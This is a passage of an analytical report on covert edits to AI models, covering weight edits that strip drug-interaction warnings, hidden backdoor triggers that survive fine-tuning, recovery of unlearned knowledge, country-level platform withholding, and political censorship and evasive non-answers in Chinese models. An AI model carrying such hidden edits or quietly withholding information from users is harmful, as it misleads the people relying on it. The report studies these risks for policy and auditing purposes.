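A single edit costs very little, but it would take more work to make sure that the warning was also gone for brand names, reworded questions and other languages. Yang and colleagues retrained a model more thoroughly, and this was still fairly cheap because an AI model wrote the harmful answers and the 7-billion-weight model needed only one chip.

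The evidence that such edits are hard to detect is more mixed. Chen, Huang and colleagues found that planting one falsehood in Llama 3 changed its scores on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning by less than 1.5 percentage points. Edits that corrected errors had similarly small effects, so the scores couldn't be used to tell good edits from bad ones. But a pharmacist who checked the assistant against a list of dangerous drug combinations would have a good chance of finding the missing warning. The same researchers' work on bias also suggests that some edits are easy to detect. If one sentence about gender raises the measured bias about race by more than 20 points, anyone who runs that test on both versions will notice the change.

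The tools are available, and their effects can last. Youssef and colleagues cite a method that plants a hidden trigger in a model in about two minutes, using 15 examples. The trigger survived later fine-tuning, so a company that fine-tuned such a model could unknowingly pass the fault on to its customers. Someone who already runs a service has less need for these tools, because they can give the model a hidden instruction instead.

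Unverified distribution is a weakness because someone can upload a sabotaged medical model under a name that resembles a well-known one. But a bad actor also has to find users. If medical models are like uncensored ones, a few accounts supply most of the downloads, and a model from an unknown account would probably go unnoticed unless a popular account repackaged it.

Youssef and colleagues rate companies that develop or fine-tune models as much less vulnerable than the public because of their expertise, except to attacks by their own employees. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The exception is important because an employee of the pharmacy chain can reach thousands of customers who already trust the company, while a stranger has to persuade somebody to download a file.

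Nobody has publicly documented a case of someone deliberately erasing or falsifying safety information in the weights of a deployed model. Chen, Huang and colleagues suspect that people may already have used these methods to plant misinformation in open models, but they don't identify a case. The lack of documented cases is only weak reassurance, because a successful edit would look like an ordinary AI mistake. There may also be few cases because people who want to mislead the public have easier ways to do it.

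### Who decides what is dangerous

Developers use the same methods to protect people. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes proposals to remove knowledge that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon or break into a computer. Some methods replace the knowledge instead, for example by retraining the model on text with the important names and terms changed.

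The methods can also make medical models safer. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) reports that training models only on medical examples improved their medical scores but made them much less safe. The paper's unlearning method kept medical scores competitive and greatly reduced the number of harmful requests the models answered.

The warning that taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding protects patients, but it could also help a poisoner. A cautious developer might therefore include drug interactions in the material it wants a model to forget. The developer would have a much better reason than the pharmacy chain, but the customer with the sore back would get the same answer.

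Whoever chooses the text for a model to forget decides what is hazardous, because the unlearning method can't determine whether the harmful or protective use of that knowledge matters more. They may not have consulted people who use the knowledge to protect others, such as pharmacists.

In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) tested whether unlearning can remove the harmful uses of a subject and keep the good ones. They had GPT-5 pick out subjects with both, such as encryption and chemical synthesis. Two graduate students, one in computer science and one in cybersecurity, checked about 1,000 of its choices. That is reasonable for an experiment, but a developer who did the same before releasing a model would be making these choices for doctors, parents and emergency workers in every country where people used it.

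The final set had 2,583 pairs of answers, one harmful and one benign, on 68 subjects. Kale and Harris trained models on both kinds, then tried to make them unlearn the harmful ones. They scored the models for helpfulness on benign questions and for harmfulness on harmful questions, then subtracted the harmfulness score from the helpfulness score. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights. The last two rows are comparisons with models that never learned the harmful answers.

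| Version of the model | Helpfulness | Harmfulness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both kinds of answer | 0.59 | 0.65 | −0.06 |
| After the simplest unlearning method | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| After the best unlearning method | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Trained on benign answers and refusals | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Trained only on benign answers | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

The simplest method made the model nearly harmless but also nearly useless. The best one kept most of the model's helpfulness but left it fairly harmful. Teaching the model to refuse worked better than any unlearning method on this measure, although the knowledge stays in the model, where someone else could uncover it.

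The best method did better on a larger model, with a difference of 0.53 on a version of Qwen with 32 billion weights. But the easiest subjects to separate varied between models, so a developer couldn't assume that a method that spared the benign uses of chemistry in one model would spare them in another. The test may also have been too easy, because different AI models wrote the harmful and the benign answers, and the unlearning may have responded to differences in style.

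Barez and colleagues point out that erasing dangerous knowledge can make a model less safe. A model without detailed knowledge of a security flaw may miss that flaw in a program it is helping to write. A health assistant whose information about toxic doses has been erased can't tell a parent that they have misread the label.

They suggest that access should depend on context, so that a security professional could get details that other people can't. A closed service could do this, but everyone who downloads an open model gets the same weights.

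Developers could at least publish what they have tried to erase, so that pharmacists and other specialists could object. A detailed list would also tell an attacker what to put back, but a general entry such as "drug interactions" would reveal little and still be enough to alert a hospital. Kale and Harris suggest testing models subject by subject, which would show when a developer had removed too much. They recognise that someone could use these methods to suppress useful facts.

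### Why erasure is often incomplete

Many unlearning methods hide knowledge without removing it. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) finds that people can sometimes recover it without access to the weights, by asking plain questions in a different format. Someone who has the weights can often restore it by retraining the model on a few examples.

A model may also be able to work out what it has lost. Barez and colleagues warn that it could reconstruct a dangerous procedure from harmless knowledge it still has. Similarly, if the pharmacy's assistant still knows that warfarin slows clotting and that ibuprofen can make the stomach bleed, it might work out the drug warning when a customer asks it to think through the risks.

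An assistant whose weights no longer contain the warning can still give it if it looks up each drug in a reliable database before answering. Han and colleagues recommend checking answers against medical sources, but they note that searches can return different results for the same question and that the sources may be out of date. They also warn that an altered model could still steer users towards wrong information. In the pharmacy example, the company that removed the warning also chooses the database.

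All of this helps people who know that something is missing. Someone looking for a poison can rephrase the question, retrain the model or search elsewhere. The customer with the sore back has no reason to do so, and will take the tablets after getting one answer that seems helpful.

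## What country-by-country filtering on internet platforms has shown

Governments have been asking internet platforms to hide content from their citizens for more than two decades. The usual compromise is withholding by country, which hides an item from users in one country but leaves it visible elsewhere. Those users often see a notice where the item would have been, whereas the pharmacy's customer sees none. Researchers have compared what platforms withheld with what they reported withholding, which provides some evidence on whether local versions stay limited and whether users hear about them.

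### How platforms came to filter by country

In April 2000 a French anti-racism group, LICRA, complained to Yahoo that its American auction site was offering hundreds of Nazi objects, whose sale French law forbids. Yahoo had a separate French site that followed French law, but anyone in France could also visit the American one. LICRA sued in Paris, and in May the court ordered Yahoo to make the auctions inaccessible from France. The Ninth Circuit, an American appeals court, later recounted the dispute in *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme et L'Antisemitisme* (2006).

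Yahoo replied that no technical solution would let it comply fully. The French court consulted three experts, who estimated that Yahoo could recognise about 70% of its users in France from their computers' network addresses. Yahoo was already doing this to show them advertisements in French. Two of the experts thought that asking people to declare their nationality when they looked for Nazi items would raise the figure to almost 90%. The third doubted that so many would answer truthfully. In November the court gave Yahoo three months to comply or face a penalty of 100,000 francs a day.

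In early 2001 Yahoo banned items that could promote or glorify hateful groups from auctions on its American site. The ban applied to buyers in the United States as well as in France. Yahoo denied that the French orders were the reason, and an American judge found copies of *Mein Kampf* and stamps with swastikas still on sale afterwards. A coalition of media organisations told the appeals court that enforcing such orders would force companies everywhere down to "the lowest common denominator", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court throws out Yahoo case over French Web restrictions* (2006). The court dismissed the case without settling whether American courts could enforce the French orders.

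Twitter (2012) announced a tool for withholding a tweet or a whole account in a single country. Until then, it could comply with one country's law only by removing a tweet for everyone. It promised to withhold content only after a valid legal request, to try to tell the user, and to show people in that country a box reading "Tweet withheld". Anyone could look up the requests on a page run with Chilling Effects, an outside website.

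Twitter argued that the tool was good for free expression because more people could still see a withheld tweet and users could check whether the company was living up to its ideals. Crary (2012), in *Twitter's new censorship plan rouses global furor*, reported worries that Twitter's commitment to free speech was weakening as it sought a larger audience and more money abroad. OpenAI's promise to mark whatever its local versions leave out relies on much the same reasoning as Twitter's defense of the tool.

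European judges later had to decide how far one country's rules should reach. EU law lets people ask a search engine to stop showing certain links when someone searches for their name. In 2015 the French data protection authority, CNIL, told Google to remove such links from every version of its search engine. Google removed them only from its European versions, and later offered to hide them from anyone searching in the requester's home country. CNIL found this inadequate and fined Google €100,000.

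In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Google had to remove the links throughout the EU but not worldwide. The judges noted that many other countries don't recognise a right to have such links removed, or balance privacy against public access differently. By then Google was choosing each user's version of its search engine by location, whatever address they typed, so users could no longer reach another country's version by typing its address, as French users had done with Yahoo's American auctions. But the court said a national authority could order worldwide removal after weighing the rights involved under its own standards.

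Nine days later the CJEU went further in *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019). Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian politician, wanted Facebook to remove a comment that Austrian courts had found defamatory. The CJEU held that EU law doesn't stop a national court from ordering a platform to remove such a comment worldwide, as long as the order respects international law. The order can also cover slightly reworded versions, provided the platform can find them without judging each one afresh. Withholding content by country is common in Europe, but a national court may be able to order its removal worldwide.

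### Counting what Twitter withheld

Outsiders could check Twitter's promises because, when a program requested a tweet, Twitter's reply included a field listing any countries where it was withholding that tweet. A researcher in Switzerland could therefore identify tweets withheld in Turkey.

Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer (2021), in *A Dataset of State-Censored Tweets*, searched for withheld tweets in an archive of about 1% of all tweets from September 2011 to June 2020. They found 583,437, from 155,715 users. The tweets were withheld in thirteen countries, but Turkey, Germany, France, India and Russia accounted for 98% of them. Twitter's own total for 2012 to July 2020 was 28,370 withheld tweets and 3,215 withheld accounts.

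The 1% sample contains twenty times as many tweets as Twitter reported in total, but the two figures count different things. The sample includes 378,286 retweets, in which one user passes on another's tweet. When Twitter withheld an entire account, it counted one account, while the sample could include any number of that account's tweets. The sample also favoured popular tweets, because each retweet gave the original another chance to appear. Elmas and colleagues made a smaller set of 39,913 tweets without that bias. This is still more than Twitter's total, but it includes tweets from accounts that Twitter withheld entirely.

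Tanash, Chen and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *The Decline of Social Media Censorship and the Rise of Self-Censorship*. They began collecting tweets from Ankara, Istanbul and Izmir about three hours after hearing of the attempted coup in Turkey on 15 July 2016, and gathered 8.5 million. They then requested each tweet from Twitter again and checked whether Turkey was listed in the field for countries where the tweet was withheld. They left out accounts that Twitter had withheld entirely, and found 142,492 withheld tweets. Almost all were retweets, and counting each original only once left 6,402. Twitter's report for July to December listed 489 withheld tweets.

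Their tweets dated from 15 July to 1 November, a shorter period than the one Twitter reported on, so the true gap could be wider than thirteenfold. It could also be narrower if Twitter withheld some of the tweets after December. A 2015 study of Turkey had also found roughly ten times as many withheld tweets as Twitter reported. Tanash and colleagues don't explain the difference. Careless record-keeping or an odd way of counting could have caused it as easily as concealment, but whatever the cause, a reader who trusted the official figure would have been badly misled.

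The count can also understate censorship, because platforms can't report on posts that frightened people take down themselves. Tanash and colleagues found 72% fewer withheld tweets after the attempted coup than in a collection from around the 2015 election, but they estimate that Twitter use in Turkey had also fallen by 43%. About 41% of the users in the later collection had deleted some of their tweets, closed their accounts or made them private. The researchers found tweets supporting Fethullah Gülen, whom the government blamed for the coup attempt, only among those that had disappeared from public view. People delete tweets for many reasons, but police were arresting people over posts that praised the coup, so fear was probably one of them.

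The evidence also disappears over time. By December 2020, users or Twitter had removed 43.7% of the withheld tweets that Elmas and colleagues had found. *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes a later attempt to collect withheld tweets from the same five countries, which lost some for similar reasons. A public archive called Lumen keeps the legal demands, but Elmas and colleagues explain that a researcher has to request each demand separately, solve a CAPTCHA, and open a PDF to find a single withheld tweet.

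### What Twitter withheld, and from whom

When Twitter introduced its tool for withholding content by country, it cited French and German bans on pro-Nazi material as an example. The accounts withheld in those two countries did seem mostly to promote the extreme right. Elsewhere, Elmas and colleagues found that withholding followed domestic politics and regional conflicts. In Turkey, the number of newly withheld users peaked during a military operation against Kurdish forces in Syria. In India, the most common hashtags concerned Kashmir. Most of the withheld users seemed to live outside the country withholding their tweets, so the tool let governments restrict who could read tweets by people their police couldn't reach.

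Some of those people were journalists. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *How Turkey silences journalists online, one removal request at a time* identified at least 59 accounts of journalists and media outlets that Twitter withheld in Turkey. One example is Abdülhamit Bilici, the last editor-in-chief of a newspaper that the government had seized and closed. He had moved to the United States and had more than 210,000 followers. A court in Ankara ordered Twitter to block his account for "promoting terrorism". The order also named tens of other accounts and websites.

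In March 2025, X (formerly Twitter) withheld the account of Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, after the main opposition party announced him as its presidential candidate. The account had 10 million followers. *State & Geopolitical Censorship on Twitter (X)* (Çetinkaya and Elmas, 2025) cites the case as the clearest conflict with owner Elon Musk's professed belief in absolute free speech.

Çetinkaya and Elmas also measured how withholding affects an account. They took 197 accounts from the earlier dataset and estimated when Twitter had withheld each one. Their estimate was the date of the first withheld tweet that was followed only by withheld tweets. They compared each account with one that had a similar number of followers and no withheld tweets. The table gives daily figures for the 30 days before and after the estimated date.

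| Daily figure | Withheld accounts | Comparison accounts |
|---|---|---|
| New followers | 140 before, 15 after | 65 before, 56 after |
| Retweets | 24 before, 18 after | 40 before, 40 after |
| Likes | 20 before, 15 after | 44 before, 50 after |
| Tweets posted | 86 before, 54 after | 62 before, 56 after |

The withheld accounts' follower growth fell by about 90%, and the drop held when Çetinkaya and Elmas lengthened the comparison periods to 150 days. The effect on posting was less clear. Posting fell over 30 days but rose when they compared the 120 days before and after. Most of these users seem to have kept posting even though their audience had almost stopped growing.

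The comparison accounts matched the withheld accounts only in size. Before they were withheld, those accounts had been gaining followers more than twice as fast, and an account that suddenly becomes popular may attract a government's attention just before its growth would have slowed anyway. The underlying archive also contains only 1% of tweets. These weaknesses make the exact figure doubtful, but they probably can't explain a fall from 140 new followers a day to 15.

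Çetinkaya and Elmas then looked at 38 Russian accounts, including Russia Today and Sputnik, which Twitter withheld throughout the EU and the United Kingdom in March 2022. They found no statistically significant change overall. Most accounts aimed at EU audiences grew more slowly or shrank, while some aimed elsewhere kept growing. This part of the study had no comparison group, and with so few accounts it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The war in Ukraine was also changing how much attention people paid to Russian media.

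The two results suggest that withholding hurts an account most when its audience lives in the country where the tweets are withheld. That is roughly what Twitter promised in 2012, since people elsewhere can still read them. It also means that withholding works well for a government mainly worried about what its own citizens read, even when those citizens can see the notice.

### How demands grew

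Twitter received 432 legal demands to remove content in the first half of 2014 and 6,651 in the second half of 2017, according to CPJ. Elmas and colleagues give a figure of 42,200 for the first half of 2020. Twitter complied at least partly with 31.2% of those demands.

Much of the early growth came from a few governments, with Turkey and Russia together making 74% of the demands between 2014 and 2017. Twitter first used the tool in Turkey in 2014, during a two-week ban on the whole platform, and the deputy prime minister soon told the press that "Twitter now toes the line". Freedom House's *Turkey*, a report on internet freedom, describes how the authorities later blocked Twitter, Facebook and YouTube repeatedly until the companies restricted particular posts or accounts. Twitter challenged Turkish demands in court, but judges accepted fewer than 3% of its objections.

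Governments would probably have asked for more removals in these years even without country-by-country filtering, because the period included a coup attempt in Turkey and several wars. But filtering may have added to the increase. A company that can hide a post in one country can no longer tell a government, as Yahoo tried to, that this is impossible, and each successful request makes another more worthwhile.

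Demands also haven't grown everywhere. In the second half of 2016, Turkey sent 75 of the 96 government requests that the blogging site Tumblr received. *Government takedown demands* (2025), from Tumblr's owner Automattic, lists only four from Turkey for the first half of 2025. Governments seem to focus their demands on the platforms where the most people would see the material.

Twitter's head of public policy, Colin Crowell, defended the tool to CPJ by arguing that the alternative was to remove content for everyone. That fairly describes the situation before 2012, but Twitter continued to remove content globally on a large scale afterward. Elmas and colleagues report that between 2012 and July 2020, Twitter removed 97,987 accounts globally after legal requests, about thirty times as many as it withheld by country. Many of the removed accounts may have broken Twitter's own rules.

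### What Meta does now

In 2012 Twitter called filtering tweets before they appeared "neither desirable nor realistic". Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, now restricts posts automatically and at scale in a few countries because local law requires it.

The number of restrictions under local law is very large but a poor guide to political censorship. Meta restricted content on Facebook and Instagram more than 84.6 million times in the second half of 2024 and 35 million times in the first half of 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). The number fell to just over 27 million in the second half of 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta attributes both falls to fewer automatic blocks in Indonesia, where these blocks peaked in early 2024. In one reporting period, Meta restricted more than 27 million items there, the vast majority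 related to gambling.

A change in how Indonesia treats betting advertisements could therefore outweigh any change in how much criticism of governments Meta hides. To learn about political demands, an outsider has to look at individual countries or at the cases Meta chooses to describe. Meta's *Case studies* include three from August 2026.

Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security asked Meta to restrict 100 Facebook pages and profiles that belonged to activists and political organisations abroad and were known for criticising the government. Meta found that none of the content broke its own rules, but it temporarily restricted 23 of the pages and profiles in Vietnam and told the affected users. It took no action on the other 77.

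In the second, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator asked Meta to restrict 183 accounts and pages, which included news reporting, political satire and posts by civil society groups. Meta restricted 91 of them in Saudi Arabia and removed the other 92 for breaking its own rules.

Those 92 show a gap in the statistics, because Meta's count of local restrictions leaves out content the company removes under its own rules. Meta's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025) describes the same procedure for orders from EU countries, in which the company first checks the content against its own rules and considers a single-country restriction only if the content passes. Automattic's figures suggest that this first step can decide most cases. Of 171 government demands, Automattic removed content for breaking its own policies in 85% and solely because of the demand in 4%. Much of that material may well have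 deserved removal, but a complaint from one government can still lead to a post being removed for everyone.

In the third case, the Vietnamese ministry wanted Meta to adjust Threads' algorithms so that fewer people would see posts and topics related to a 2025 traffic incident. If Meta refused, it risked restrictions on access to Threads in Vietnam. Meta concluded that the content broke none of its rules and didn't qualify for demotion. But to keep the service available, it removed specific topics from Threads' list of trending subjects in Vietnam. Users could still find the posts by searching and see them in their feeds.

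Meta conceded less than the ministry had asked for, but the change was harder to notice than a withheld post, because a list of popular topics looks complete even when topics are missing. Meta mentions notifying the affected users in the other two cases, but not in this one.

Meta has improved its notices in other respects. When it restricts content at the request of a government or court, it usually tells users which authority asked and where the restriction applies. It doesn't yet do this in Mexico, Costa Rica, Colombia, Argentina, Brazil, Hong Kong or India, mainly because of what it calls "legal obligations and regulatory considerations". Users there may know that a post is restricted without knowing which authority to challenge.

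### How much European moderation is national

Since 2023 the EU has collected records far more detailed than the companies' own reports. Under the Digital Services Act, large platforms must give a reason for each decision to remove or restrict content and send a copy to a public database. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million of these records, which eight platforms submitted between September 2023 and January 2024.

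The platforms applied 99.13% of their moderation decisions throughout the EU or the European Economic Area, which also includes Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The other 0.87% amounted to about four million decisions in four months. Only TikTok, YouTube and X reported a noticeable amount of moderation in particular countries. Germany had the most decisions that applied to it alone, at 588,000.

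The database suggests that withholding by country mostly isn't breaking the European internet into national pieces. Such a split should be easiest to see in Europe, because the member states keep many of their own laws on illegal speech. But other researchers who studied the same database found that platforms usually cited their own rules instead of the law. People in Poland and Portugal lose access to the same posts largely because the same company's rules apply in both countries.

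A platform may apply a decision everywhere without anyone having considered the local context. Papaevangelou and Votta found that automatic decisions were faster and more likely to apply everywhere, whereas decisions for a single country more often involved human reviewers. When TikTok made decisions for France alone, the typical delay was more than 30 days.

The records also have serious gaps. The platforms write them themselves, don't link them to the posts concerned, and in this sample never recorded a post's language. Facebook's decisions applied almost exclusively across the EU or EEA, although Meta's stated procedure includes restrictions in single member states. Such restrictions may be rare, or some may be missing from the database. X reported that people made all its decisions, and did so on the day they found the content, which contradicts its own transparency reports. Papaevangelou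 and Votta cite another study, which found that X sent the database 466,000 records while reporting more than two million actions for the same period. As in Turkey in 2016, outsiders found the discrepancy because they could compare the company's figures with a second source.

### How far the comparison holds for altered models

Suppose a government doesn't want schoolchildren to read about a massacre that its army committed. If it asks a platform to hide an article, the article stays online in other countries, its author probably gets a message, and readers inside the country may see a notice. If the education ministry instead trains the subject out of an open model and gives the edited model to schools, a pupil who asks about the year of the massacre gets a fluent answer about other things.

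| | Withheld post | Altered open model |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | A particular post or account | Potentially any answer that touches on the subject |
| What the user sees | Usually a notice | An ordinary answer, unless the deployer adds a notice |
| Who is likely to complain | The author | Only someone who notices that something is missing |
| Who can refuse the change | The platform | Often nobody, if the government alters the model itself |
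| What others can compare it with | The post, until somebody deletes it | The base model, if they know which one it was |

The ability to refuse may be the most important of these differences. Twitter complied at least partly with only 24% of Turkey's demands between 2014 and 2017, and Meta took no action on 77 of the 100 pages and profiles that Vietnam named. Both companies also published some information about what they had done. A ministry that alters an open model for its own schools doesn't need a company's agreement, so there is no company to refuse the request or list it in a transparency report.

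On the other hand, the ministry has to find users for its model. A government that presses Facebook to hide a page reaches millions of existing users. A school's model reaches only its pupils, who may have a different one on their phones. To change what most citizens hear, the government would have to press the private companies that offer AI models, or block the ones that refuse. That would be much more like Turkey's dealings with Twitter, and some of those companies might publish the demands.

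A model is also harder to audit by counting. Each tweet has its own ID number, and Twitter either listed it as withheld in Turkey or didn't, which made an exact figure like 6,402 tweets possible. Nobody could count the facts a language model omits as exactly, because the model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and an omission, like the pharmacy's missing warning, can have an innocent cause.

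When Twitter hides a post about Kashmir from users in India, posts about cricket stay the same. But retraining a model to avoid Kashmir might also change what it tells people about Pakistan, or about something with no obvious connection, just as removing refusals made models more optimistic about Polish shares. If a hundred organisations each alter a model for their own country, their versions could differ in ways that none of them intended. Only testing the versions of chatbots that companies and governments have actually made would show whether they differ like this.

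Open models leave researchers better off in one respect, because the original stays available. Almost half of the withheld tweets in the Elmas dataset disappeared within a few years, and researchers could study the rest only if Twitter was willing to supply them. A base model that thousands of people have downloaded won't disappear, so researchers can compare it with an altered version. They still need access to the altered version, though, and the comparison may not reveal every change.

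Models trained to steer away from a subject are more like the Threads case than any withheld tweet. Meta changed what a system brought to people's attention but left the posts up, so there was no obvious place for a notice. These models pose the same difficulty. A deployer could still say on the page where people use the model that local law has affected its answers about certain events, and list those events. That would be less precise than Twitter's box, which appears in place of the missing tweet.

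Deployers could also copy the field that Twitter attached to each tweet. Researchers learned much more from it than from Twitter's reports, because software could read it and it covered individual tweets, not just totals. A model variant could come with a similar file naming its base model, the authority that asked for each change and the subjects affected. Like the badge that Youssef and colleagues suggest, the file would depend on the modifier's honesty, so it would be most useful if outsiders could also test the model. Tanash and colleagues could show that Twitter's figure of 489 was far too low only because they had their own set of 8.5 million tweets to check it against.

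## Country versions and political edits of AI models

AI models already give different political answers depending on who made them and what language the user writes in. Some of these differences are unintended results of the text the models were trained on, but others are deliberate. Chinese developers restrict their models to comply with Chinese law, an American company has retrained a Chinese model to remove such restrictions, and OpenAI has worked on a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates.

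### What Chinese law requires

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures, took effect on 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu explain the rules in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). Article 4 requires companies to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before launch. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that 611 services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025.

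The government leaves companies to work out how to comply, and the internet regulator checks the results. After a campaign from April to July 2025, the regulator reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that two other companies had become better at detecting and blocking politically sensitive content. BaiChuan's change can affect a model's weights, whereas blocking software usually remains part of the company's own service.

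### What Chinese models hold back

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. Many concerned protests, dissidents or other subjects that the government has censored online. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan's model refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. ChatGLM was the only Chinese model tested that predated the Interim Measures. Its lower refusal rate is consistent with the law having increased refusals, but one model is weak evidence.

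Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models.

Pan and Xu doubt that learning from a censored internet fully explains the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models. Asking the same model in English instead of Chinese changed its refusal rate much less than switching from a Chinese model to an American one. The gap also shrank on less sensitive questions. But they say they haven't shown that regulation caused it. Seven of their nine models date from 2023.

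*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment on current models. The models received requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, in which only the cities and the name of the government changed. The table shows how often the models refused in English.

| Where the activity takes place | Four Chinese models | Four American models |
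|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| A fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it pointed the user to official channels. The results for fictional places show that the models weren't just reacting to any mention of a location. American models were also more cautious about China than about anywhere else, although the pattern is much weaker in them.

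The Chinese models were especially reluctant to help people organise. They refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise support for the government, compared with 23.6% of requests that only expressed support for it. Earlier researchers found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that might lead to collective action. The models drew this distinction less sharply than the censors, refusing 42% of requests that only criticised a government.

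Counting only refusals makes the models look more open in Chinese than they are. In Chinese, 23% of the answers to political requests avoided helping without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. A school that checked a model by counting refusals would miss these answers.

Liu and colleagues counted a block by the company's service as a refusal by the model, so their figures don't show what someone would get from a downloaded copy.

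### What is in the weights and what the service adds

DeepSeek's R1, an open model released in January 2025, has political restrictions in its weights. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English questions that R1 wouldn't answer properly, after discarding any that one of three other models treated as harmful. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped the reasoning on these questions. It gave a stock answer favourable to China 97.3% of the time and refused outright the other 2.7%.

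The researchers chose the questions because R1 failed on them, so the collection can't show how often R1 fails in general. They therefore wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, and R1 failed on every question for 66 of the subjects. When they translated the original collection, R1 withheld a proper answer to 99.6% of the questions in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. Yet it would summarise or translate articles that the Chinese authorities had censored.

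R1 was unusually strict for an open Chinese model. DeepSeek's general-purpose model V3 failed on 13.4% of the same questions, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030. QwQ was much stricter on Alibaba's own website than as a downloaded file, so people using the two versions could reasonably have formed opposite views of the model.

More recent tests have found the same split. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions through Moonshot's API but answered all 20 when the researchers sent identical requests through another company. The restriction was therefore probably in Moonshot's service. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned an error code for some questions about Taiwan, which suggests that a filter blocked them before they reached the model.

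R1's smaller relatives are harder to classify. DeepSeek trained several existing models on R1's output, and Naseh and colleagues found that the largest of them withheld only 0.15% of answers. But in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager, Wendler and colleagues found that the same model refused requests on a wide range of subjects sensitive in China. The two teams used different questions and different tests for refusal, which may explain some of the disagreement. A low refusal rate on one set of questions is therefore weak evidence by itself that a model is uncensored.

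A model may answer a question but leave out information. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an audit of R1, conducted through DeepSeek's official API, that found few outright refusals. But R1 sometimes included sensitive material in its written reasoning and then left it out of the answer, particularly when a question mentioned the Chinese government or used language that might mobilise people.

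### R1 1776

Perplexity, an American company that makes an AI search engine, retrained R1 in February 2025 to remove its political restrictions. It called the result R1 1776 and published the weights. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, Perplexity identified about 300 subjects that R1 avoided, collected 40,000 questions about them in several languages, and retrained the model on factual answers. Perplexity said that finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was one of the hardest parts, but it didn't disclose where the answers came from.

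Perplexity promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information" on the model's Hugging Face page, *R1 1776*. It tested the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using people and AI models to judge whether its answers were evasive or overly sanitised. It also reported that the new version did as well as the original in mathematics and reasoning.

Independent tests support the claim that R1 1776 answers more questions. Naseh and colleagues gave it all 10,030 questions that R1 had failed on and found no refusals or stock answers.

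The claim about accuracy is weaker. Naseh and colleagues also found a way to get the original R1 to answer, and compared the two models on 600 questions. One AI judge rated the original's answer more accurate in 58.2% of cases, and another in 62.5%. In one example, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests, which a judge marked as false. AI judges make mistakes, and a preference between two answers doesn't show how often either is wrong. But the original evidently had much of the information already, and Perplexity's retraining may have added errors.

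The retraining also did not simply give R1 an American outlook. GPT-4.1 compared the original and retrained models' answers with those of OpenAI's o3-mini, and rated the original's answers as closer 69.8% of the time.

Rager and colleagues found a different problem in a smaller version of R1 1776, with 70 billion weights. When they rounded the weights to save memory, the model refused to discuss ten groups of politically sensitive subjects that it discussed at full precision. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had tested the full-precision version but was serving the rounded one through its API, so some customers were getting restrictions the company said it had removed. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues used the same API and saw no refusals, so they may have run their test after the fix or tested a different version.

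Proud and Fram found that rounding undid some of their unlearning, and it seems to have had much the same effect on Perplexity's edit. Hugging Face lists twelve rounded versions of the full-size R1 1776. A school that chose one of them would need to test that file rather than rely on Perplexity's results.

### OpenAI and the United Arab Emirates

OpenAI published its policy on local versions on 6 February 2026. The same day, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was developing one with G42 for the UAE. G42 is an AI company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. People familiar with the project said the version would suit the country's language, political outlook and speech restrictions. Someone who had worked on it said the UAE hoped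 the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

That seems to contradict OpenAI's promise that a local version won't change the substance or balance of facts. But OpenAI officials told Albergotti that the special version was for the government's own use, and that the public would still get the global ChatGPT, with a notice wherever Emirati law required a restriction. Who the version is for matters because several of OpenAI's promises cover only the products it offers directly to consumers. The table compares the two versions, using the February policy and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave.

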